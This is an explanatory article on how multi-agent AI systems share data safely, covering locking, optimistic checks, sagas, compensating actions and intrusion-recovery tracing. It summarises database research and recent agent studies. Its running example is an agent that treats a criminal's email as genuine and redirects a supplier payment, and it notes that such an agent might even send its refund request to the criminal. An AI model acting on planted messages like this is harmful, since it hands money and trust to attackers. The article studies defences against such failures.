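In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) often saw this kind of deadlock when they ran pairs of agents under two-phase locking. They took ten tasks from benchmarks for office work and server management, and wrote a second task to conflict with each. The agents read widely before they changed anything, so each soon held read locks on things the other needed to change. The trials averaged 0.81 deadlocks each, and running the two agents together was only 1.04 times as fast as running them one after the other.

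Deadlocks were so rare in the databases of 1981 that Gray compared them to miracles, but he warned that their frequency seemed to rise with the square of the number of concurrent transactions and the fourth power of transaction size. By that rule, transactions ten times as large would deadlock 10,000 times as often. The rule can't hold exactly once deadlocks are common, but it suggests why agents that read much of a system before acting run into deadlocks.

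Aborting one agent's task to break a deadlock can waste minutes of model work. Lyu and colleagues note that aborting may be impossible if the agent has already changed a live system that can't roll the change back.

Making agents take locks in a fixed order can prevent deadlocks. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with a classic puzzle in which five diners sit in a ring and each needs both neighbouring forks to eat. When all the diners moved at once, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of episodes and GPT-5.2 in 25%, while diners that moved at random deadlocked in 13%. When told which fork to pick up first, the Gemini agents did not deadlock in any of 20 episodes. Exchanging three rounds of messages before each move also worked, but one round barely helped. These models are no longer the best available, but the larger limitation is that a fixed order requires agents to know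 in advance what they will need, and they often find out only as they go.

Agents also manage locks badly. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an experiment at the coding-tool company Cursor in which agents coordinated through a shared file with a lock. They held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without acquiring it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Software around the agents can take and release locks for them so that they don't forget, but they still have to wait for each other.

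### Gray's travel agent

Gray gave an early account of the underlying problem in 1981, using the example of a human travel agent. The travel agent books a flight, a car and a hotel, collects the tickets and bills the customer, who may still cancel the trip. The customer thinks of this as one transaction, but for the airline, the flight booking is a complete transaction by itself. Once the booking has committed, the travel agent can't abort it and has to cancel it with another transaction.

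Gray proposed treating each booking as a nested transaction, a smaller transaction inside the larger one. Whenever a nested transaction runs, the system logs the action that would cancel it, and if the trip falls through, the system carries out the logged actions. As a last resort, the logged action could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". The drawback is that outsiders can see each booking before the whole trip has committed.

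The other difficulty was that travel plans can stay open for weeks, and thousands of open plans holding locks would block each other. Gray suggested that only transactions actively making changes should hold locks, while "sleeping" ones should hold none. An agent waiting for a manager's approval would count as sleeping.

Letting other transactions read and overwrite a sleeping transaction's changes gives up strictness. Restoring a before image is no longer safe, so the system needs undo steps that work in any order, such as subtracting a cancelled deposit from the current balance. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far this trick would generalise. It works for sums but not for bank details, because one account number replaces another.

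Korth (1995), in *The Double Life of the Transaction Abstraction*, traced the difficulty to people giving input while a transaction runs. A person may then sit idle when the transaction has to wait, and if it aborts, someone may have to be told that hours of work are being undone.

### Ways to share a record

Suppose a shop asks Agent C to cancel an order and Agent D to change the delivery address on the same order. Each agent reads the order, works out what to do and writes its change. Agent D should not change an order that Agent C has already cancelled.

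The simplest method is to lock the order during each tool call:

1. Agent C locks the order, reads it and releases the lock.
2. Agent D does the same, and both now believe that the order is open.
3. Agent C locks the order, cancels it and releases the lock.
4. Agent D locks the order and changes the address, relying on what it read in step 2.

Each call was safe by itself, but no lock covered the time between reading and writing, which is nearly all of an agent's working time. The schedule of whole tasks is also not strict, because Agent D can overwrite Agent C's change while Agent C's task is still open.

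Locking the order for the whole task fixes this. Agent D can't read the order until Agent C has finished, and then it sees that the order was cancelled. This makes the schedule strict and serializable, but it also brings back the 140-minute queue.

A third method, optimistic concurrency control, replaces locks with a check at the end. Both agents work at the same time and keep their changes private. When Agent D finishes, the system checks whether any data Agent D read has since changed. The order has changed, so the system discards Agent D's work and Agent D starts again. This method is also strict, because no agent can see another's changes before they commit.

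Late checks work well when conflicts are rare, but in the worst case they save no time. If the eight agents all start together and every commit invalidates the other agents' work, one agent finishes every 20 minutes and the last finishes after 160 minutes, as with locks. But the agents have done 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 task runs instead of eight.

The measured overhead varies a lot. Late checks caused 0.95 aborts per trial on the conflicting pairs that Lyu and colleagues built. The checks were slightly slower than running the agents in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that a form of late checking added only about 8% more tokens on one workload, while locking raised the cost to as much as 2.3 times the normal level. One likely reason for the difference between the studies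 is that each of Khan's operations is a single read, model response and write, so a retry repeats much less work.

A fourth method gives each agent its own copy of the files and merges the copies later, so aborting an agent's work only requires deleting its copy. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system in which agents with separate copies succeeded on 63.3% of tasks. Agents sharing one copy succeeded on 55.5%, below the 57.2% for a single agent.

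Cursor also moved to separate copies. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that hundreds of agents working with separate copies made up to about 1,000 commits (saved code changes) an hour. When Cursor required the code to be fully correct before every commit, a single typo could halt the whole system, so it accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommended a clean-up before release. Accepting errors may be sensible for a draft web browser, but not for payments.

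Merging can also miss conflicts. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent renames a function while another writes code that calls it by its old name. If the two changes are in different files, a line-by-line merge succeeds, but the program breaks. Private copies keep unfinished work apart, so the schedule can be strict, but it may not be serializable. Many live systems also can't be copied.

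Atomix, described earlier, sequences transactions separately for each resource, so a transaction on this order doesn't have to wait for work on other orders.

### Letting the agent repair its own work

Lyu and colleagues propose a different remedy: the system tells an agent what has changed, and the agent fixes only the affected part of its work. In their main example, Agent 1 repairs several online services running a faulty version of some software, while Agent 2 sets up a trial copy of one of them. Agent 2 reads the version number before the repair, and Agent 1 lists the services before the trial copy exists. Both report success, but the trial copy is left on the faulty version. The agents changed different things, so dividing up what each may change would not have prevented this.

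| Method | Time | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locks held for the whole task | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Check at the end | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| Notify and repair | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

With notify and repair, Agent 2 learned of the new version and corrected one setting. Across all ten pairs, this method was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn and used 15% more tokens. It failed in five of 100 trials because an agent misjudged whether a change mattered.

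Changes take effect immediately, so the method isn't strict. If changes arrive in the wrong order, the system undoes them and reapplies them in the right one. It therefore needs an undo step for each of these changes, and it delays emails and payments until all the agents earlier in the order have committed.

### Strict towards whom?

| Method | Is it strict between the agents? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
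| Lock each call | No | Conflicting changes |
| Lock the whole task | Yes | Waiting and deadlocks |
| Check at the end | Yes, if changes stay private | Repeated work |
| Private copies | Yes, until the merge | Conflicts that the merge misses |
| Atomix | Only for effects it holds back | Waiting or repeated work on shared resources |
| Notify and repair | No | Relies on undo steps and the agent's judgement |

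Atomix is only partly strict. It makes reversible changes immediately, so another transaction may start work before those changes are final. That transaction still can't commit until the earlier one has ended, so the protection for these changes is closer to recoverability than to strictness.

None of these methods controls what outside parties do. A company can lock its own record of a hotel booking, but the hotel can still act on the booking before the task commits. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limitation in order to work with ordinary web services.

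### Atomix's contention test

Mohammadi and colleagues tested several of these methods by having agents cancel and modify the same shop order. The agents called the small model GPT-4o-mini between reading and writing. A conflict occurred when two agents each committed a change based on data that the other had made obsolete. They ran 100 trials with four agents and 30 with eight. They measured waiting times separately, with agents that worked on different orders and paused briefly instead of calling the model.

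| Method | Conflicts per run, 4 agents | Conflicts per run, 8 agents | Wait on unrelated orders, 4 agents | Wait on unrelated orders, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock the whole task | 0 | 0 | 45 ms | 105 ms |
| Check at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock each call | 3 | 7 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| No coordination | 3 | 7 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Locking each call was no better than doing nothing. Checking at the end avoided the conflicts by rejecting three commits per run with four agents and seven with eight, as you would expect if only one agent can commit first and the others have to redo their work.

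The whole-task lock covered the entire workflow, so it made agents wait even when they were working on unrelated orders. A lock on each order would have avoided that. When four agents worked on the same order, with the pause in place of the model, the average wait was 112 milliseconds. It would be far longer if each agent spent minutes planning.

Atomix recorded no conflicts, waiting or rejected commits in this test, but the waiting times count only blocking and leave out any work that Atomix repeats after reading outdated data. In a harder test, which added faulty tool calls and used real model calls of about 0.7 seconds, Atomix waited 635 milliseconds per run, compared with 1,651 for a lock on the whole workflow.

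Atomix's advantage over the single lock shrinks as agents' work overlaps more, because agents changing the same record have to take turns under any method. Atomix completed about five times as many transactions per step as the single lock when the agents used different resources, but only 1.66 times as many when they all used the same ones.

### Letting only checked work spread

Isolation can also protect an agent from its own failed attempts. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun et al., August 2026) treats a whole task as a transaction but divides it into smaller units, rather like Gray's nested transactions. In each unit, the agent explores the data with read-only code, carries out a step of the analysis, and submits the result to a check.

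To check a step, the system looks for errors in running the code, has a model review the step, and uses a small second model to estimate how well the evidence supports the agent's choices. If the step passes, its changes enter the shared workspace and the agent's memory. If it fails, the system discards it so that later steps don't build on it, and the agent can try again up to twice.

Sun and colleagues tested this on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. With the model Qwen3.5, their system scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gap was smaller, 77.4% to 74.2%, and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61.

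To see how much the isolation mattered, they let failed steps change the workspace and memory, and the score in one of the six subject areas fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. This is good evidence that an agent does worse when its failed attempts stay in view, but the experiment didn't include several agents competing for the same data. For such cases, Sun and colleagues propose separate resources for independent agents, branches that are merged later for agents building something together, and sealed-off environments for agents trying rival solutions. They don't compare these policies experimentally.

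### How small should a transaction be?

The waiting times are a reason to keep transactions small, but a single tool call is too small, as the order example shows. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend "the smallest unit of agent intent whose effects must settle together". In practice, they suggest that a transaction cover one phase of reading, planning and writing, rather than a single call or an entire long workflow.

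An agent should do its slow work before it takes any locks. It can read and plan freely, then open a short transaction that rechecks the facts its plan depends on and writes the changes. If the transaction takes one second, the last of eight agents waits seven seconds instead of 140 minutes. Some agents may find that the facts have changed and have to plan again, so this saves the most time when the agents need the same record but rely on different facts in it.

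The units of data can also be too small. When Mohammadi and colleagues made the descriptions of what each tool touched too narrow, Atomix allowed 66 conflicts in 200 trials. Descriptions that were too broad caused no conflicts, although they can make agents wait unnecessarily.

Splitting a task removes some protection. Each piece can pass its own check while the combination breaks a rule, as with the over-budget trip and the leaked key described earlier. Other people can also change things between pieces, so the agent has to recheck the facts each time.

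The supplier task can be split into two transactions without much loss. In the first, Agent A stores the new bank details as a proposal beside the old ones and commits within seconds. Somebody then phones the supplier while no transaction is open, so nobody holds a lock during the call. If the supplier confirms the change, the second transaction checks that the record is still the same, replaces the old details, and releases the payment and the email. If the call exposes the fraud, the company deletes the proposal.

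Agent B doesn't have to wait for the phone call. It reads the old details, which are correct if the message was fraudulent. If the supplier has changed banks, the second transaction also has to correct the payments that Agent B scheduled in the meantime.

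## What can compensating actions repair?

Agent B may have committed its schedule of payments to the criminal's account before anyone discovers the supplier fraud. If so, it is too late to abort that work, and somebody has to cancel the payments and schedule new ones. This is called compensation, which means taking a new action to offset an earlier one without erasing the fact that it happened.

Accountants used compensating actions long before computers. Gray describes their rule that nobody alters the books. Whoever finds an error marks it and adds a new entry to offset it, so the books keep a complete history. How much the new entry can repair depends on what other people and programs did before it was added.

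### Sagas

In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) turned compensation into a general method for long tasks. Transactions that last for hours or days make shorter ones wait, so they proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of small transactions, called a saga, and letting other people's work run between them.

Each step Ti commits as soon as it finishes, and each has a compensating step Ci. If every step succeeds, the saga is simply T1 T2 … Tn. If the step after Tj fails, the system works backwards:

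T1 T2 … Tj Cj … C2 C1

A saga runs its compensating actions in reverse order because later steps may rely on earlier ones. If it opens an account and then deposits money, it has to withdraw the money before it can close the account.

For a saga, the database guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating steps "amend a partial execution". This is weaker than the guarantee of an abort, which removes the partial work entirely. A saga also lacks isolation, because anyone can read a step's result once the step commits, even if the saga later fails.

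A book on Safari Books Online gives the example of a customer who deposits a bad cheque and then applies for a loan. The loan officer sees the higher balance and approves the loan. When the cheque bounces, the bank deducts the amount of the cheque from the account, but the customer still has the loan.

If the deposit and the cheque's clearing count as one long transaction, this schedule is unrecoverable, because the loan commits after reading a value that the bank later reverses. A saga permits such schedules and relies on repairing them afterwards. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a guide for software designers, therefore describes a saga as ending "completed or compensated", but never rolled back in the database sense.

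### When compensation leaves no trace

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, worked out what a correct repair should achieve. They wanted to undo a transaction whose results others had already read, without forcing those others to abort. Call the transaction T, its compensation C, and the transactions that depend on it D. They set three requirements:

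1. If nothing happens between T and C, then C restores exactly what T changed.
2. Other transactions see the data either before C starts or after it finishes, never halfway through.
3. If a condition held before T and the dependent transactions left it true, C must leave it true as well.

These requirements still allow C to leave traces of T in other people's work. To find out whether it has, compare what happened with an imaginary history in which T never ran. Both start from the same state S:

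result of T, D, C from S = result of D alone from S

If the two results are equal, the compensation has removed every effect of T from the database, including its indirect effects.

This happens when D's operations commute with C's, meaning their order makes no difference. Suppose a balance starts at $10. T adds $2, D adds $5 and C subtracts $2, which leaves $15. D alone would also have left $15. Since additions and subtractions can be done in any order, C could just as well have come straight after T and cancelled it.

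The result holds only if D doesn't make a decision based on the balance. If D approves a loan only when the balance is above $11, it approves the loan after T but would have refused it without T. C then corrects the balance but leaves the loan approved.

Compensating actions can sometimes completely repair even an unrecoverable schedule. In the earlier example, T1 changed x from 1 to 2, and T2 read x, stored x + 1 in y and committed. Compensating for T1 restores x to 1 but leaves y at 3 when it should be 2. If T2 had only recorded that x was positive, it would have written the same thing whether x was 1 or 2, and restoring x would have been enough.

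An exact match is often unnecessary, so the theory also allows weaker comparisons. Suppose a hotel has 40 guests and an agent books a room for one more. The kitchen sees the total of 41 and orders 51 breakfasts, which includes ten spares. The agent then cancels the booking. Without the booking, the kitchen would have ordered 50, so the cancellation hasn't undone every effect, but every guest still gets breakfast.

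These results are less encouraging for agents than for ordinary programs. An agent chooses its next action based on what it has read, so it often makes decisions like the loan officer's. In the supplier example, Agent B copied the new account number into its payment schedule. Restoring the old number in the supplier's record doesn't change that copy, so Agent B's payments would still go to the criminal. A full repair needs a second compensating action for Agent B's work.

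### Where to put the decisive step

Some steps have no adequate compensation, so the order of a saga's steps matters. The arc42 guide sorts steps into three kinds. A compensable step has a compensating action. Once the pivot step commits, the saga can only go forward. A retriable step will eventually succeed if the system keeps trying it.

To keep a task from stopping halfway, the system runs the compensable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. It compensates for the earlier steps if something fails before the pivot commits, and retries until the work is finished if something fails afterwards.

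For Agent A, the payment is the pivot:

| Step | Kind | If a step fails | If the fraud is discovered later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the new bank details | Compensable | Restore the old details | Restore the old details, unless someone has since corrected them |
| Pay the invoice | Pivot | Restore the old details and stop | Ask the banks to freeze the money, and pay the real supplier |
| Email a confirmation | Retriable | Send it again | Send a correction |

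Agent A already worked in this order in the original example. The order made no difference because no step failed, and a saga starts compensating only when something reports a failure. But the rule does imply that the check, a phone call to the supplier, should come just before the payment, while the earlier steps are still easy to undo.

After the payment, compensation mostly determines who bears the loss. If the company sent a criminal $10,000 that was meant to pay a supplier's invoice, it still owes the supplier $10,000. Paying the supplier settles the debt, but the company has then spent $20,000 and can recover only what the banks can freeze and return.

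The rule also doesn't work for a task with two steps that can each fail permanently and can't be undone. Suppose an agent has to buy a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable concert ticket, and either could sell out. Whichever it buys first may be useless if the other then sells out. The agent can reduce this risk by buying the scarcer one first, or remove it by paying more for a refundable fare.

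### Agent systems that compensate

GoEX, a 2024 proposal, was an early suggestion to use compensation for language-model agents. It would let people judge an agent's action after seeing its result, with an undo feature and limits on the damage an action could do.

In a traditional saga, a programmer writes each compensating step by hand. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses language models to build the saga instead. A person approves a plan, such as a $5,000 trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, and the models turn it into a workflow with one agent to make each booking and another to cancel it. A separate validation agent checks each result before it commits. If a check fails, a coordinator identifies the affected bookings and cancels them in reverse order.

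In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested the system on four planning problems and compared it with four models working without it. In one problem, friends have to collect people from an airport, run two errands and reach a wedding by 3:00. At 1:00, an accident triples travel times near the airport. In DeepSeek R1's revised plan, a driver who had reached the airport at 12:40 set off for it again after 1:00. Claude 3.7 detected the accident but didn't adjust the driving time.

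SagaLLM avoids such mistakes by keeping a permanent record of what has already happened. It then changes only the part of the plan that the accident affects:

new journey time = time already driven + M × time remaining

Here M is the slowdown. If a driver is 10 minutes into a 40-minute journey when travel times triple, the whole journey takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes.

This is good evidence that an external record helps a model revise a plan, at least for models of early 2025. The tests provide little evidence about undoing actions, because "compensation" in them meant changing a timetable. No agent had to cancel a real booking, and Chang and Geng report no success rate for rollbacks. GPT-o1, one of the models tested without SagaLLM, also found a schedule that got everyone to the wedding on time.

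Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach alongside POLAR, their system for refusing actions that it can't reverse. The SagaLLM version raised the average score in seven of the 18 combinations of model and customer-service domain, and POLAR raised it in eight. With the SagaLLM version, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 0.030 to 0.157 on telecom tasks, but the two strongest models scored lower in all three domains. Both systems' scores measure completed tasks, not how often the compensations worked.

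STRATUS, a 2025 system from IBM Research and the University of Illinois, repairs faults in cloud services. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system groups the agent's repairs into short transactions and scores how severe the fault is. An undo agent lists the actions taken and, if a transaction makes the score worse, reverses that transaction's actions, starting with the latest.

Suppose three services are down, and an agent changes a setting and two more go down. The undo agent restores the setting, and those two recover. The original fault is still there, but the agent hasn't added to it and can try something else.

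STRATUS also rejects destructive actions it couldn't reverse, such as deleting a database. The blogger miclchen explains in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that the agent must then find a reversible alternative or ask a person. According to the same post, agents with these rules did significantly better on cloud repair tests than agents without transactions. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, cautions that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

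Cloud repair suits this method because a service's health is easy to measure without relying on the agent's opinion. The same kind of measurement would have missed the supplier fraud. After Agent A paid the criminal, every system was working and the company had one fewer unpaid invoice, so a severity score might even have improved.

### How compensation fails

The simplest failure is that nobody has written a compensating action. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that the logic is specific to each application and hard to generalise, so every tool needs its own. For some actions, no later step can adequately repair the effect. In the Atomix trials described earlier, 400 of 500 unwanted emails still went out with compensation alone.

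A system may also fail to run a compensation because it has no record of it. SagaLLM records a step's compensation after the step commits. If the machine crashes between the two, a booking made in that step stands, but the recovery log has no instruction to cancel it. Documentation from JBoss, a maker of server software, describes delaying the commit until the system has logged the compensation. A crash between the two can then leave an instruction to cancel a booking that was never made, so the compensation must first check whether there is anything to cancel.

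Other compensations run as planned but do the wrong thing. Even and Spelt's *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing* studies a program that adds links to a document. Deleting a link undoes the addition only if the link wasn't already there. If it was, the original action changed nothing, and the deletion removes somebody else's work. An agent could make the same mistake with access to a folder. It grants Alice access that she already has, the task fails, and the compensation takes her access away.

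In Even and Spelt's solution, the original action reports whether it changed anything, and the undo step depends on that report. They also showed how to use a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that an undo step works from every possible starting state. The proof covers only an undo that comes straight after the action, the first of Korth and colleagues' three requirements. Chang and Geng leave formal checks of compensations written by models to future work.

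A correct compensation can still fail when it runs. Korth and colleagues' theory treats a decision to compensate as final, so the system must keep trying until the compensation finishes, even after a crash. It may therefore run the same step twice. Third Bit's *The Saga Pattern* requires every compensation to be idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Otherwise, if the bank's reply to a refund request is lost, the system could retry and issue a second refund.

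Retries matter more as sagas get longer. If each of five compensations works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five work only 77% of the time. If the system can retry each one once with the same chance of success, that rises to about 99%. But retrying won't help if a hotel's cancellation deadline has passed. In that case, Microsoft recommends that the system alert a person and provide as much information as possible.

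Even a successful compensation can leave costs behind. Colombo and Pace (2011) note in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* that a bank may charge a fee for reversing a transfer. Such costs add up for an agent that learns by trial and error. If it books and cancels five flights at $50 a time, it has lost $250 even though every saga ended properly.

Agents create a problem that traditional sagas didn't have, because the model that made the mistake may also write or run the repair. Agent A treats the criminal's message as if it came from the supplier. If somebody tells it to recover the payment, it may write to the address in that message to request a refund.

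*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a way to limit this risk when agents repair online services. The agent can build a repair only from seven basic operations, and a small conventional program checks each plan before it runs. If the program rejects a plan, it reports which rule the plan broke, and the agent gets up to three attempts. A second agent then reviews the accepted plan. These restrictions prevent the first agent from acting outside the permitted set, but it still chooses which permitted operation to use, and a refund request to the wrong address could satisfy all the rules.

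Nobody yet knows how often agents' compensations succeed in practice. *Always-On Agents* found that researchers study rollback as a mechanism but almost never measure how well it works, and that they have no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent. *UndoBench* (2026) is an attempt to fill this gap. It tests whether an agent that can do a task can also recover when the task is interrupted, using 36 business workflows and 36 faults that occur at different points before or after an outside system has changed.

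### Gray's later verdict

In *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray*, a 2006 interview in The Register, Gray said that 25 years of attempts to build large transactions out of smaller ones had met with "not much success". People who built workflow systems had mostly come to agree with accountants that, once a transaction has gone wrong, the best anyone can do is run a new one that reverses its effects as far as possible. The last resort was still to ask a person, as in Gray's 1981 travel-agent example.

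This verdict applied to work that crosses organisational boundaries. Gray still thought transactions were "wonderful inside an organisation", and believed that actions stay reversible as long as everything stays inside the system. Atomix and Cordon fit this view, since they keep an agent's effects inside the system for longer. Compensation is for effects that have already left the system, so workflow systems' reliance on it is a poor reason to release an agent's actions early.

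Gray's last resort was a person because the leftover cases, such as persuading a hotel to waive a fee, need judgement. A capable agent could handle some of them. For the supplier fraud, a person is still the safer choice, because the repair begins with deciding which messages to believe. That person can phone the bank and restore the old details within minutes, but can't cancel Agent B's payments until they find out about them.

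## How is damage traced when later work has built on an error?

Agent B's payments will keep going to the criminal until somebody works out that they depend on the fraudulent bank details. A strict schedule doesn't help, because Agent B read those details after Agent A had committed. Cascading aborts don't help either, since they work only on tasks that haven't committed.

In *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks*, Jajodia, Ammann and Liu (2001) studied this problem for the US Air Force. They assumed that some attacks on a database would succeed and that the attacker's transactions would commit. Restoring a backup from before the attack removes the damage but also all the good work done since, and more of that work is lost the longer the attack goes unnoticed. They therefore looked for ways to undo only the damage.

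### The repair algorithm

The basic method needs a list of the bad transactions, which a person or a detector supplies, and a log of every read and write in order. The repair program goes through the log from the first bad transaction and keeps a list of "dirty" items, whose current values may be wrong.

1. When a bad transaction writes an item, the program adds the item to the dirty list.
2. When another transaction reads a dirty item, the program marks that transaction as affected and adds everything it writes to the list.
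3. When a transaction that has read nothing dirty overwrites a dirty item, the program takes the item off the list.
4. At the end of the log, the program restores each item that is still dirty to the last value written by an unmarked transaction.
5. The program reruns the affected transactions in their original order. It does not rerun the bad ones.

Suppose the company's agents and staff complete six tasks, one after another, before anyone discovers the fraud:

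| Task | Reads | Writes | Status | Dirty items afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Agent A changes the supplier's bank details | The criminal's email | Bank details | Bad | Bank details |
| T2: Agent B schedules payments | Bank details | Payment schedule | Affected | Bank details, payment schedule |
| T3: An agent updates the holiday rota | Staff list | Rota | Unaffected | Bank details, payment schedule |
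| T4: An agent forecasts the company's spending by account | Payment schedule | Forecast | Affected | Bank details, payment schedule, forecast |
| T5: A clerk types in genuine new bank details | Nothing in the database | Bank details | Unaffected | Payment schedule, forecast |
| T6: An agent drafts a contract for the supplier | Bank details | Contract | Unaffected | Payment schedule, forecast |

The final sets are:

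- Bad: {T1}
- Affected: {T2, T4}
- Unaffected: {T3, T5, T6}
- Items to restore: {payment schedule, forecast}

The program restores the old schedule and forecast, then reruns T2 and T4. This time T2 reads the clerk's details and schedules the payments to the right account.

Restoring a backup from before T1 would have thrown away the rota, the clerk's correction and the contract. Undoing T1 alone would have been worse, because restoring its before image would have erased the correction and left Agent B's payments going to the criminal.

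The result depends heavily on what each task reads. If an agent had done T5 and read the supplier's record before changing it, the program would have marked T5 as affected. The bank details would have stayed dirty, so the program would have marked T6 too, leaving only the holiday rota intact.

### What the log has to contain

Databases usually log writes so they can recover from a crash. Jajodia and colleagues pointed out that the systems of their time kept no record of which transactions had read from which others, so nobody could tell the damaged work from the rest. They proposed either logging the reads or working them out from each program's code and inputs.

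An agent has no fixed program to analyse, but its harness handles every tool call and result. If the harness saves these calls and results, it has most of the read log that ordinary databases lack.

New transactions may also read dirty items during repair and spread the damage. The simplest algorithms avoid this by stopping all other work, which may be what an attacker wants. Jajodia and colleagues therefore developed versions that run alongside new transactions. Liu and Jajodia warn that a long detection delay makes the damage harder to confine. One precaution is to freeze everything written since the error and release each item once tracing shows that it is undamaged.

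Tracing can also undo more than necessary. If a criminal inflates an account's balance and a customer then makes a deposit, the algorithm marks the deposit, although subtracting the false amount would be enough. *Rewriting histories* (2000), by the same three researchers, describes an algorithm that reorders the log to put the unaffected good transactions first, then looks for others it can save among the rest.

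### Retro: undoing an attack on a computer

In *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), Kim, Wang and colleagues applied tracing to a whole Linux computer. In their main example, an attacker called Eve breaks in, adds an account for herself, and alters a program for making PDF files so that it restarts her hidden software. Other people then log in and use the altered program.

The Retro system logs what every program reads and writes and takes regular snapshots of the files. After an attack, the administrator identifies the first bad action. Retro restores the files that the action changed and treats the action as if it had done nothing. It then reruns each legitimate action whose inputs are now different, and does the same for any later actions whose inputs those reruns change, until nothing else changes.

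Retro avoids a lot of rerunning by comparing inputs. For example, Alice's login reads the password file that Eve altered. But the login uses only Alice's entry, which Eve didn't touch, so Retro doesn't rerun it.

In one test, an intruder had changed the administrator's password. Retro had to repair one process (a running program), two smaller functions and four files. Without the comparison, it would have repaired 430 processes and 274 files.

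Retro repaired all the damage in ten test attacks, two of which the researchers had recorded from real intruders. Six repairs needed no human help. In two, the user only had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the other two, someone had to redo some work by hand.

In one of those two, the attacker had replaced the program that handles remote logins, so every later login depended on it. Repairing the machine meant asking users to repeat every session, which the researchers admitted would be impractical on a real system.

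Retro's logging slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. The most demanding workloads ran up to 127% slower and produced 100 to 150 GB a day. A 2 TB disk could hold more than a year of logs for the website but only about two weeks for the most demanding workloads. Retro can't directly repair an attack once it has deleted the logs from that time, so the operator has to keep logs for longer than an attack is likely to go undetected.

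Retro also assumes that the attacker hasn't tampered with the logs or snapshots. A company that wants to trace its agents' actions should keep the logs where the agents can't edit them.

### Warp: repairing an attack nobody has found

Retro needs an administrator to find the original break-in. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) presents Warp, which removes this step for attacks that exploit a software bug. The administrator supplies the patch that fixes the bug, and Warp reruns past requests with the patched code. Warp leaves a request alone unless its result changes. A changed result means the request may have exploited the bug, so Warp keeps the new result and traces what else that result changes.

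Warp keeps old versions of each database row, so it can restore a few rows without disturbing the rest. It also records what users type and click in their browsers. If a user edited a page that contained malicious code, Warp can open a clean copy of the page and repeat the edits there.

The researchers tested Warp on a wiki with 100 users, using five software bugs and one case of an administrator giving someone access by mistake. Warp repaired all six. Only four users in total had to resolve a conflict themselves, such as an edit they no longer had permission to make.

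Repair time depended on how far the effects had spread. In four of the scenarios, Warp reran between 13 and 22 of about 1,000 page visits and finished in under 30 seconds, while the original work had taken about 180 seconds of computing time. In the other two, it had to rerun every page visit, which took almost half an hour.

An operator could try the same thing with agents. After the supplier fraud, the company might add a rule that nobody may change bank details based only on an email, then rerun past tasks to see which ones come out differently. But agents don't reliably produce the same result twice, as Kraishan's trials showed, so a different result would often be unrelated to the new rule.

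Warp has a similar problem with random functions, and it replays their recorded results to prevent irrelevant differences. A harness could likewise reuse the model's saved reply whenever its input is unchanged. This would work well if the new rule is a filter in the harness, since most inputs would stay the same. If the rule is a sentence added to the model's instructions, every input changes and none of the saved replies can be reused.

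Warp can't undo the disclosure of private data, but it can help identify the affected users. Its repairs are also limited to one application. Chandra's later thesis, *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications*, extends the method to damage that spreads between applications. Agents would often need this because a single task can involve several services.

### Too many dependencies

The idea of tracing an error through later work predates these systems. Gray described a proposal by Davies and Bjork for a database that would keep every old value and the chain of work that depended on it. If someone corrected a value, the database could pass the correction down the chain. The bookkeeping and expected poor performance put off most people who looked at the idea, and Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

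If each task's result feeds two later tasks, an error in one result reaches two tasks in the first round, four in the second and 1,024 in the tenth.

Retro and Warp log only direct reads and writes, so their logs grow in proportion to the work, and they follow the chains only when somebody asks for a repair. In one test, Retro repaired a small attack in 0.3 seconds, and the same attack in 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times larger. Storing the records is therefore manageable, at least on one machine. A repair still takes a long time if the error has affected most of the later work, or if the system can't rule that out.

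Agents make the second problem worse because they read so much. An agent typically puts everything it reads into one context, the text the model receives as input, and any part of that text might influence what it writes next. Suppose 1% of a company's records are dirty and each task reads records at random. The chance of reading at least one dirty record is about 5% for a task that reads five records and 63% for one that reads 100. If a task reads a dirty record, the basic algorithm would mark everything the task wrote.

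Many of these dependencies are false, because the agent may have ignored the dirty record. Retro can often rule out a false dependency by rerunning one small function and checking that its answer is the same. Checking an agent this way requires another call to the model, which takes more compute and may give a different answer even if the dirty record had no effect. Starting each task with a fresh context that contains only the records it needs takes less compute and can prevent false dependencies.

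### Missing dependencies

Tracing can also miss damage if information travels outside the log. In the six-task example, a manager might read the forecast and tell a colleague to close an account that seems inactive. The algorithm would correct the forecast, but nothing in the log would connect the forecast to the closed account.

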